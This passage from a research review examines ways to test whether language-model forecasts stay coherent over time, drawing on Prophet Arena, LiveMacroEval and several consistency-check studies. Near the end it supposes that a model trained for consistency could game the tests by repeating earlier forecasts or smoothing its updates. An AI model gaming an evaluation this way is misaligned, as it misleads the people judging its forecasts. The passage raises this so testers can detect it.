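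On each date, a search agent based on GPT-4o collects news, and every model receives the same results along with the latest Kalshi prices. The prompt doesn't include the model's earlier forecasts or the earlier news, so each call is stateless and evidence can disappear from one date to the next. The price partly makes up for this. If an article moved the market on Monday and Wednesday's search misses it, Wednesday's price still reflects the article.

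Yang and colleagues analysed 1,367 events that had resolved before 11 October 2025, three quarters of them in sport. The models' and the market's forecasts both became more accurate as the outcome approached. Several leading models were more accurate than the market far in advance, but less accurate near the end. Overall, GPT-5's Brier score was 0.184 and the market's 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. Newer models have since replaced all the models in the study.

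Yang and colleagues attribute the market's late lead to its faster response to breaking news. This can't be the whole explanation, because each prompt included the market price at the time of the forecast, and any model could have matched the market by repeating that price. The models fell behind because they moved away from the price in the wrong direction or by too much.

The curves also don't show how individual forecasts changed. An event that opens two days before it closes contributes only to the late part of the curve, so the early and late averages cover different sets of events. Measuring revisions requires pairs of forecasts for the same event.

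### Caution when the market is nearly certain

Yang and colleagues plotted model forecasts against market prices for markets that resolved Yes. Most models forecast below the price, especially when it was close to 100%. Llama 4 Scout's forecasts were the furthest below, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the market more closely. Because the plot includes only events that happened, a model with useful information of its own should on average have forecast above the price. The caution is therefore probably real, although when the price is 99%, a forecast can miss by much more below it than above it.

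*AIA Forecaster* also reports that a model may answer 60% when the right forecast is 85%, and corrects for this by pushing the final probabilities away from 50%. Some caution may have been justified in Prophet Arena, where all five models Yang and colleagues highlight were slightly better calibrated than the market price.

A cautious forecaster can pass both coherence tests until the outcome arrives. Suppose a model gives the price $m_t$ a weight of $w$ and otherwise answers 50%:

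$$x_t = w\,m_t + (1-w)\,0.5 .$$

If the price is a martingale, $x_t$ is one too, because multiplying by a constant and adding another create no drift. The model's movement and uncertainty reduction are both $w^2$ times the market's, so their ratio is the same as the market's.

Suppose a market starts at 50% and moves to 95% or 5%, and the outcome it favors happens 95% of the time. With $w = 0.8$, the model moves from 50% to 86% or 14%. Its movement and uncertainty reduction are both 0.13, so it passes the test exactly. Events the model puts at 86% happen 95% of the time, so those forecasts rise by nine points on average when the outcomes are added. Over the whole path, movement is 0.185 and uncertainty reduction is 0.25, a ratio of 0.74. A tester who included the outcomes would find underreaction, although the model had followed every price change at a fixed rate.

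### How a copied price hides a model's own updating

With $w = 1$, the model copies the market's path, so it passes or fails the tests as the market does, and the result doesn't measure how the model handles news. The model also copies the market's flaws. Prophet Arena's prompt gives the price of the last trade, which in a quiet market can jump between buyers' bids and sellers' asking prices without any news. Such jumps can matter, since very small trades caused most of the excess movement that Augenblick and Rabin found on Betfair.

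A model that copies an old price follows the same path with a delay, but nothing in its prompts predicts the direction of its revisions, so it can still pass a coherence test. On ForecastBench, the delay measurably reduces accuracy. Over 3,175 resolved questions, the price ten days before the due date had a Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the price on the due date. If prices are rational, the difference of 0.0076 should equal the average squared price change over those ten days, the same as if every price had moved by about 9 points. Anyone could check this with the benchmark's files, but that would test the markets rather than the models.

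Partly copying the price can hide even severe instability in a model's forecasts. In an invented example, a model that isn't shown the price ignores the news and answers around 50%, with sampling noise of 10 points. When shown the price, it gives the price a weight of 80%.

| Forecaster | Movement over ten revisions | Uncertainty reduction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1 |
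| Model without the price | 0.200 | 0 | none |
| Model with the price | 0.072 | 0.064 | 1.13 |

The price reduces the noise to a fifth of its size and cuts its contribution to movement to a twenty-fifth. The model would then look steadier than Augenblick and Rabin's volunteers, whose ratio was 1.20, even though it cannot update on news.

A tester who wants to know how a model updates therefore needs forecasts made without the market price. Yang and colleagues compared forecasts for 100 events made with market data, with news, and with both. The models were nearly as accurate on average with market data alone as with both, which suggests that they relied mostly on the price. The news-only forecasts would be the right ones to test for coherence if the same events had been forecast on several dates.

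### Hourly estimates of economic statistics

LiveMacroEval (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*) is the benchmark that repeats its forecasts most often, but it collects nowcasts rather than probabilities. A nowcast estimates a statistic for the current or just-ended period before its official release. Every hour, agents searched the web and estimated 16 US indicators, such as inflation, unemployment and house sales. Forecasting for each indicator began in the last week of the month being estimated and ended at the release.

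The prompt contained instructions for the agent to look for expert forecasts and market moves, but no earlier estimates or market price. For indicators released from December 2025 to May 2026, GPT-5 tied with the median forecast of professional economists surveyed by Bloomberg. The score weights each error by how strongly surprises in that indicator usually move share prices. The code and data are public.

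Hourly estimates make it possible to match a revision to its cause. GPT-5's estimate of March inflation stayed around 2.7% until 8 April 2026, then jumped to about 3% within hours. A report that morning showed that petrol stocks had fallen more than expected, and that afternoon the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published minutes that warned of inflation. The size of the jump fits a rough calculation of the effect of petrol prices. The official figure, released on 10 April, was 3.3%. But Zhao and colleagues chose this case after seeing the data, and elsewhere they describe the estimates before the release as around 2.6%, so the jump may not have lasted.

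A model's forecast can change from hour to hour without any new information when the model adjusts its own calculation by judgement. Zhao and colleagues read GPT-5's explanations and found that its final estimate differed from its calculation in 69.5% of the cases where they could compare the two. In one example, GPT-5 started with quarterly economic output of $24,066 billion and a growth rate of 1.3% a year. It applied the whole annual rate to one quarter and got $24,379 billion, then "shaved" the result to $24,050 billion, which turned growth into a small decline.

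### Tests of live revisions

Zhao and colleagues ran three tests on the agents' estimates to see whether the agents copied economists or the regional Federal Reserve banks, which publish their own nowcasts.

The first comparison checked whether the agents' estimates ended up at the public forecast, as they would if the agents were copying it. In 196 series, their last estimates were a median of 0.42 standard deviations from the Bloomberg figure, where one standard deviation is the typical size of the surprise when the statistic comes out. More than two weeks before the release, the gap was 0.49 standard deviations, and in the last six hours it was 0.41. Within a series, the gap did not tend to narrow.

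If an agent copied a public forecast of inflation or economic growth, the day-to-day changes in its own forecast would correlate with those in the public one at perhaps 0.8 or more. Across 20 combinations of agent, indicator and public forecast, the median absolute correlation was 0.11, and half the correlations were negative.

Finally, they checked whether GPT-5's largest revisions tended to come within a day of a Federal Reserve bank's update. Large revisions were less likely than revisions overall to fall in that window, by 4 percentage points for the Atlanta bank's updates and 10 points for the Cleveland bank's.

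These results are good evidence against copying, but they also raise concerns about how the agents update. The Atlanta bank revises its estimate when important data come out, and the agents could read the same data. An agent that used the data well should have tended to revise at the same times and in the same direction, even without copying. As Zhao and colleagues say, correlations near zero are what one would expect if most of the agents' daily changes were noise. However, the public forecasts change on few days, which also lowers the correlation.

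None of the three tests checks whether earlier revisions predict later ones. The data would allow this check, since the martingale property applies to forecasts of a quantity if each estimate is the model's expected value. But the prompt asked for a "best numeric estimate", which could also mean the most likely value. The movement test isn't possible because it requires the model's variance, and the agents gave only single numbers.

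A newer comparison by Zhao and colleagues comes closer to a test of coherence. In July and August 2026, they ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in three versions and measured how far its last estimate was from the Bloomberg figure. These distances are the surprises the model was in effect predicting. For a forecaster who knows the Bloomberg figure, let $S$ be the actual surprise. Then

$$\big|E[S \mid I_t]\big| \le E\big[\,|S| \,\big|\, I_t\big] ,$$

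because possible surprises in opposite directions partly cancel in the average on the left. The predicted surprises of a coherent forecaster therefore can't be larger on average than the actual ones.

The ordinary agent's predicted surprises averaged 0.97 standard deviations, while the actual surprises averaged 0.62. It got the direction right 38% of the time. A team of agents, in which one checked another's work, predicted surprises averaging 0.26 and got the direction right 54% of the time. The ordinary agent far exceeded the limit, but Bloomberg sells its survey to subscribers, so the agent may not have known the economists' forecast. An agent that lacks information the economists have can be far from their forecast without being incoherent. Two months of releases are also a small sample.

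### What the published data would allow

The table compares the benchmarks whose records could support a test over time, or that come close.

| Benchmark | Same question on several dates? | Evidence | Market price in the prompt? | Public records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | no, by design | differs by entrant | yes, ten days old; some runs without it | forecast files, but not outside entrants' prompts |
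| Prophet Arena | yes, at halving intervals | same search results for all models | yes, current | a set of 100 events |
| Metaculus tournaments | scores use one moment | each bot's own research | not in the fixed prompt | code, data and the fixed prompt |
| LiveMacroEval | yes, hourly | each agent's own searches | no | code and data |

Prophet Arena's full records would be the best source for both tests. A tester would only have to pair each forecast with the next one for the same market. The uneven spacing of the forecast dates doesn't affect either test, but it makes correlating successive revisions more complicated, since each interval is half as long as the last.

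The 1,367 events contain 72,136 yes/no markets, about 53 per event, and a tester must group them by event. If revisions typically vary by 10 points, a test on 100 events grouped this way would have an 80% chance of detecting an average drift of about 2.8 points. The tester should also leave out questions with deadlines after October 2025, because those could have entered the set only by resolving Yes early.

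*When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) gives a method for testing betting prices during live games. It compares each price change with the change in a benchmark probability, then checks whether any remaining gap predicts the next price change. The same method could test whether the gap between a model's forecast and the price in Prophet Arena predicts the model's next revision. Prophet Arena's prompt includes the price, so a gap that closes predictably would be a failure of coherence. In LiveMacroEval, where the prompt supplies no benchmark figure, the same result might only mean that the model found the news later.

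Sampling noise would distort this test too, because a forecast that is high by chance creates a gap that tends to close. *AIA Forecaster* calls single runs unstable and combines several, so the noise is probably large enough to matter. Prophet Arena's procedure calls for only one forecast per model per date, so a tester would have to correct for noise using earlier dates instead of repeated draws. In LiveMacroEval, estimates made an hour apart with no news in between are almost repeated answers, although each agent's searches may have found different pages.

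The documents a model read on each date are harder to replace. Without them, a tester can't tell whether a reversal came from the model or from a search that missed the previous day's article. In LiveMacroEval, 98.6% of GPT-5's explanations name their sources, but a web address doesn't show what the page contained when the model read it. For tournament entries, even the software around the model may be unknown. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of 12 benchmark papers that found some didn't describe this software.

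The model version is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues list models by names such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning settings but no dated versions, so readers can't tell from the list whether a model was updated during the collection period.

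## Questions that resolve long after training

Live benchmarks mostly use questions that resolve within weeks or months, because they score forecasts against outcomes. People also want forecasts for decades ahead, such as whether a country will meet its 2050 climate target, and nobody can score those in time to choose between models. The tests for drift and excess volatility work on questions that haven't resolved, so a tester needs only a model's forecasts from two or more dates.

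Similar tests help when an answer exists but people can't judge it. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. People therefore can't reliably check its rating of a single position, which runs from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). But the rating should barely change after the program plays the move it considers best. Across 400,000 positions, it changed by more than 0.1 in 2.6% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.03%. In one position from a master-level game, playing the program's recommended move cut its estimated chance of winning from 68% to zero.

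### Related forecasts at one moment

Fluri and colleagues tested forecasting by comparing a model's answers to related questions at a single moment. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about events as far off as 2050. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 100%, and rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. The predicted 100-metre world record shouldn't get slower in later years. The probabilities of two events, and of each event given the other, should satisfy Bayes' rule. The table gives the share of cases in which the answers violated a check by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

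| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 improved least on Bayes' rule, but the thresholds for a strong violation aren't comparable across tests. The violation score for Bayes' rule is a square root, so a gap of four percentage points counts as a strong violation, while the negation check requires a gap of 20 points. Sampling noise accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test.

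In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) put ten such checks on a common scale, the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. They treat the model's probabilities as market prices. A trader who moves the price of an event from $p$ to $p'$ earns $\log(p'/p)$ if the event happens and $\log\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$ if it doesn't.

Suppose a model gives 70% to one wording of a question and 40% to another. A trader then moves both prices to 55.5%. If the event happens, the trader gains 0.327 on the second wording and loses 0.232 on the first. If it doesn't, the trader gains 0.394 on the first and loses 0.299 on the second. The profit is 0.095 either way. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least 0.01, which is about what a model would lose by giving 50% to an event and 60% to its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini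 failed more than half of the negation checks.

One of the ten checks compares a forecast with the average of its conditional forecasts:

$$P(A) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \mid \text{not } B)\,\big(1-P(B)\big) .$$

In one of their examples, $A$ is the space industry earning over $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and $B$ is the Democrats winning the US House of Representatives in 2026. If a model assigns $A$ a probability of 40% given $B$ and 30% given not-$B$, and assigns $B$ a probability of 60%, then its forecast for $A$ should be 36%. This is the martingale property for one possible piece of news, except that the model's updates are hypothetical.

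### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues compared inconsistency with Brier scores for about a dozen forecasters, each a language model with a particular prompt. In the table, a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions made from news |
|---|---|---|
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
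| $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Forecast against average of conditional forecasts | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Error rate on a general-knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Consistency predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam did, so much of the correlation may come from better models being both more consistent and more accurate. The check most like the martingale property was an unreliable guide to accuracy, since under a second measure of inconsistency their correlation was 0.77 on one set of questions and 0.06 on the other. There were only a dozen forecasters, several of them based on the same model, which is too few to settle how well consistency predicts accuracy.

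Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a stronger link between coherence and accuracy. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events about a share's return the next day, and repeated this for 100 combinations of share and date. They computed the largest profit per dollar staked that a trader could guarantee by betting at each model's probabilities. The profit ranged from 0.002 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, and its rank correlation with the Brier score was 0.91. But several models had knowledge cutoffs after the test period. A model that had memorized the returns would be more accurate and more coherent, which could have strengthened the correlation.

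gpt-oss-120b also forecast a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit was 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, compared with 0.0021 for the next day. The distant forecasts were less coherent, but the incoherence didn't grow between two and ten years. The difference may come from their longer and more complicated prompts. The model's incoherence also rose when a prompt included an irrelevant remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%.

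All of these correlations with accuracy come from short-range questions, as does the link *Martingale Score* reports between drift and worse Brier scores. Whether they hold for events decades away is unknown.

### Forcing forecasts to agree

If inconsistent forecasters are less accurate, making their forecasts consistent might improve them. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. Their system asked the model related questions, calculated the prices the trader would move its answers to, and used the adjusted price as the new forecast. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they weren't reliably more consistent on other checks or reliably more accurate.

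A guaranteed profit means that the adjusted forecasts score better in total across the set of related questions, whatever happens, but not necessarily on each question. In the rewording example, the trader always loses on one of the two wordings, so a user who asked the question in that wording would get a worse forecast after the adjustment.

Improving one kind of consistency can leave others unchanged or make them worse. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer a question and its negation together, strong violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations of the rewording check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

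### What a test over time adds

A forecaster that picked a new set of probabilities at random every morning, with each set obeying the rules of probability, would pass every check made at a single moment. Its forecast for an event in 2056 might still be 80% on Monday and 20% on Tuesday, which a test comparing forecasts over time would catch. A forecaster that always gives 60% to an event and 60% to its negation would pass the test over time but fail a check that the two probabilities sum to 100%.

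In the paper's 2024 version, Paleka and colleagues write that they have no separate check for Bayesian updates because their checks on conditional probabilities already cover them. But those checks test only a model's conditional forecasts, not whether it updates to match them once the condition is settled. A tester can record a model's forecasts of $A$ conditional on $B$, wait until $B$ is settled, and ask about $A$ again. The US midterm elections took place in November 2026, so a tester can now tell a model who won the House and see whether its forecast moves to the conditional forecast it gave in advance.

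Other news may also affect the forecasts in the meantime, so the tester needs many such questions. Regressing the actual revisions on the predicted ones should give a slope of about 1. A slope of 0.5 would mean the model revises its forecasts only half as much as it predicted. This combined test uses only events that resolve soon, even if $A$ itself won't resolve until 2056.

Forecasts that influence events are harder to test. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance of a water shortage, the city builds a reservoir in response, and the forecast falls to 10%. A forecaster that expected the city to respond would have started lower, so repeated falls like this are predictable drift. But a tester may wrongly attribute them to how the model handles news. Fluri and colleagues note that their checks don't account for predictions that change outcomes.

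### How many calls a thirty-year question needs

Suppose a model gives a 30% chance to an event that will be settled 30 years from now. If the model is coherent, the squared changes in its forecast should add up to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. Spread evenly over 360 months, that is about 0.00058 a month, so a typical monthly change is the square root, about 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points. A model that answers in multiples of five percentage points can't express most changes of that size.

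Sampling noise can easily hide such small changes. For AuditForecast with GPT-5.4, Cao, Du and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.041 between runs. Noise of that size adds 2 × 0.041² = 0.0034 to the movement each month, about six times as much as news does. Averaging $K$ calls on each date divides this contribution by $K$, so it takes 58 calls per date to cut it to a tenth of the movement from news.

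Asking less often helps a great deal. Each revision then contains more news, and there are fewer dates on which to ask.

| Interval between forecasts | Typical change from news | Movement from noise relative to news, one call per date | Calls per date to cut this to a tenth | Total calls over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.024 | 5.8 | 58 | 20,938 |
| Three months | 0.042 | 1.9 | 20 | 2,420 |
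| One year | 0.084 | 0.48 | 5 | 155 |
| Five years | 0.187 | 0.10 | 1 | 7 |

The noise may be smaller if the model doesn't search. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, gpt-oss-120b had no search tool and gave the same answer in all five calls on 95% of questions. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, four calls a month would be enough. The tester can also subtract the noise instead of averaging it away, but this requires a very accurate estimate of its variance. When noise contributes about six times as much to the measured movement as news does, a 5% error in that estimate changes the result by 29% of the news's contribution.

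Waiting 30 years for a test result is impractical, but in a one-year test, the small expected movement is a more serious problem than noise. The expected movement is only 0.007 per question, so it takes about 430 questions to reach the total movement of 3 that Augenblick and Rabin recommend for the movement test. Even then, the test could detect only large faults. For forecasts near 30%, the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction typically varies by 0.033 from question to question. A 20% excess in movement would add only 0.0014, so detecting it would take about 4,500 independent questions, even without any noise.

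Drift is much easier to detect. With one call at the start of the year and one at the end, news and noise together make revisions vary by about 10 points. About 200 independent questions are therefore again enough to detect an average drift of two points, compared with 140 without noise. Finding that many independent questions is hard because one breakthrough in fusion power could move forecasts of energy prices, emissions and uranium demand at once.

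These figures assume that news arrives evenly. If it comes in lumps, the expected total over 30 years is still 0.21, but any single year may contain almost none of it. Suppose the question is whether a particular volcano will erupt within 30 years, with a 30% chance overall and the same small chance every month. Each month without an eruption lowers the forecast by about 0.07 points, and an eruption in the first few years raises it by about 70 points. If a tester follows 100 such independent questions for a year, there is a 30% chance that no eruption occurs. The tester would then see only small falls and might mistake them for drift.

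Most of the news may also come shortly before a question resolves. If only a tenth of the movement from news occurs in the first ten years, noise from single monthly calls adds 19 times as much movement as news does during that decade. Reducing the noise to a tenth of the movement from news would take 192 calls per date.

Testing is easier when news arrives in a few large pieces on dates known in advance. Suppose three scheduled scientific assessments account equally for all of a forecast's movement. Each would typically move the forecast by 26 points, and the noise from querying the model once before and once after each assessment would add only 5% to the movement. The tester should take the dates from the published schedule, not pick out the important reports in hindsight.

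### Successive models as one forecaster

A tester who can't wait for a question to resolve can put it to several existing models, without a search tool. If one model's training data end in 2023, the next one's in 2024 and so on, their forecasts for 2056 form a probability path. The path should be a martingale if each model has all the previous model's information plus another year of news.

A person who always consults the newest model receives one sequence of forecasts and can correct any predictable drift in it, even if different models are different forecasters and need not agree. On the related question of roles, *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), a paper on testing models against the axioms of rational choice, recommends testing consistency within one fixed role, because it isn't clear that probabilities given in different roles should match.

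The greater difficulty is that developers change model size and training methods at the same time as they add data. If a new model is more cautious and moves every forecast a fifth of the way towards 50%, a forecast of 10% becomes 18%. That 8-point shift is larger than the 5.5 points that a year of news would typically move such a forecast if the event is 30 years away. The added caution also affects every question at once, so five successive models provide only four observations of what happens when a developer changes its methods, no matter how many questions the tester asks.

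The tester can partly correct for style by giving each model short-range questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff. If the new model's forecasts on these are too close to 50%, the tester can adjust its long-range forecasts by the same amount. This assumes the model is equally cautious at both ranges.

A cleaner solution is to train a series of models by the same method on text up to different dates. ChronoGPT is a family of models whose training text stops at a fixed date. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (Chun He, 2026) uses a version trained only on text from before 2000 to check whether later knowledge explains how well models predict share returns from news. If the models in such a series had the same size and training method, the tester could attribute differences between their forecasts mostly to the added text. The tester would also know many of the outcomes,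 since a model whose text ends in 1999 can forecast events in 2025 and later models in the series can give updated forecasts of the same events.

ChronoGPT captures less of what a text contains than larger models do, as He points out. A weak model might pass the tests because it hardly reacts to a year of news. Random differences between training runs would also add noise that repeated calls to one model can't average out, so each date would need several separately trained models.

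Using ordinary large models for past periods isn't a good substitute. In one study, Llama-2 was better than an older model, RoBERTa, at predicting returns from a company's earlier news coverage, but this advantage had largely disappeared by the end of the period covered by Llama-2's training data. According to a calculation in the same study, memory of later outcomes could account for this pattern.

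### Models that learn to pass

A forecaster can be coherent without knowing anything about the future. As Andrews and Sarkar note, a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent, and a forecast that never changes passes every test while the question is open. Outcomes eventually show that such forecasters are poor on short-range questions, but on long-range ones this takes decades. A coherence test can therefore rule out a long-range forecaster but can't show that it is good.

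The problem gets worse if developers train models to pass coherence tests. Andrews proposes adding the guaranteed trading profit as a penalty alongside other training signals, because calculating it requires no outcomes. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to score well on consistency without becoming more accurate. On a test over time, the easiest way to do this is to repeat the previous forecast. A model could also smooth its forecasts by spreading each update over many dates.

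Smoothing is the easier problem to detect. Suppose a model moves only halfway to the right forecast on each date. After news that justifies a rise of 12 points, its forecast rises by 6, then 3, then 1.5. Each revision predicts the next, and the total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, is a third of what it should be. A tester would notice both signs unless sampling noise hid them.

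A model that repeats its last forecast makes no revisions, so the tester needs other questions to detect the copying. If a model forecasts 40% given $B$ and then repeats its earlier 36% after $B$ happens, its forecasts are inconsistent. The model could avoid this by giving the same forecast with or without $B$, so the tester should choose events that have to matter. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance that something will happen by 2030 and a 30% chance that it will happen by 2056. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2030, those forecasts imply a chance of 0.2/0.9, or 22%, unless other news has arrived. A model that still answers 30% on most such questions is copying, and the tester can find this out in four years.

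Combining coherence with accuracy on short-range questions makes cheating harder. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a model for both. For each question from ForecastBench, they generated related ones, such as its negation and versions with higher or lower thresholds. GPT-5.1 searched the web and forecast each question separately, giving its reasons. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read the forecasts and reasons for each group of related questions together and produced new forecasts. Its training gave about equal weight to penalties for the Brier score, violations of consistency, and distance from the original forecasts.

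On 1,587 questions published after the smaller model's release, the system lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138, a 9.3% improvement, and reduced violations by 82% to 90%. Other methods did worse on at least one of these two measures.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of order between thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasons | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
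| Nearest consistent set of forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model asked to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

Consistency therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but it seems to have contributed little to the gain. Without the written reasons, the trained model improved the Brier score by only 2.7%. Most of the improvement probably came from combining the evidence behind several forecasts.

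Yuan, Alur and colleagues also explain why moving to the nearest consistent forecasts helps so little. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second chance can't be higher than the first, and the nearest consistent answer is 45% for both. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the new pair is closer to the truth overall, but the first forecast, which was correct, is now five points too high.

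The generated questions had no outcomes in the training data, so they affected training only through the penalties for inconsistency and for distance from the original forecasts. Long-range questions could be used in the same way, with a penalty for predictable drift, while short-range questions provide the outcomes. Accuracy gains carried over to one group of unscored questions, the negations, whose Brier score improved by 20%. But the answer to a negation follows directly from the answer to the original question, while an event in 2056 is not so closely linked to anything that will resolve this year.

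Training on outcomes alone can also improve consistency on more distant questions. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained the small model Qwen3-8B to forecast and then tested it on Paleka and colleagues' questions, which resolve by 2028. The guaranteed profit from trading against its forecasts fell by 15% overall, although the model became less consistent on negations. Kim and colleagues instead penalized drift without making their model less accurate, but they tested it on repeated answers to the same question, not on forecasts that change with news.

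None of these experiments rules out a model that has learned to follow the news on questions that will soon be scored and repeat its earlier forecasts on the rest. Questions that resolve in two to five years would reveal some of this behaviour, since a model that updates properly on one-month questions but hardly at all on three-year ones is unlikely to do better on thirty-year ones. A more direct check would use a model whose training data ends at a fixed date. A tester could train a forecaster on short-range outcomes from before 2000 and see whether its forecasts for 2025 were both coherent and accurate.
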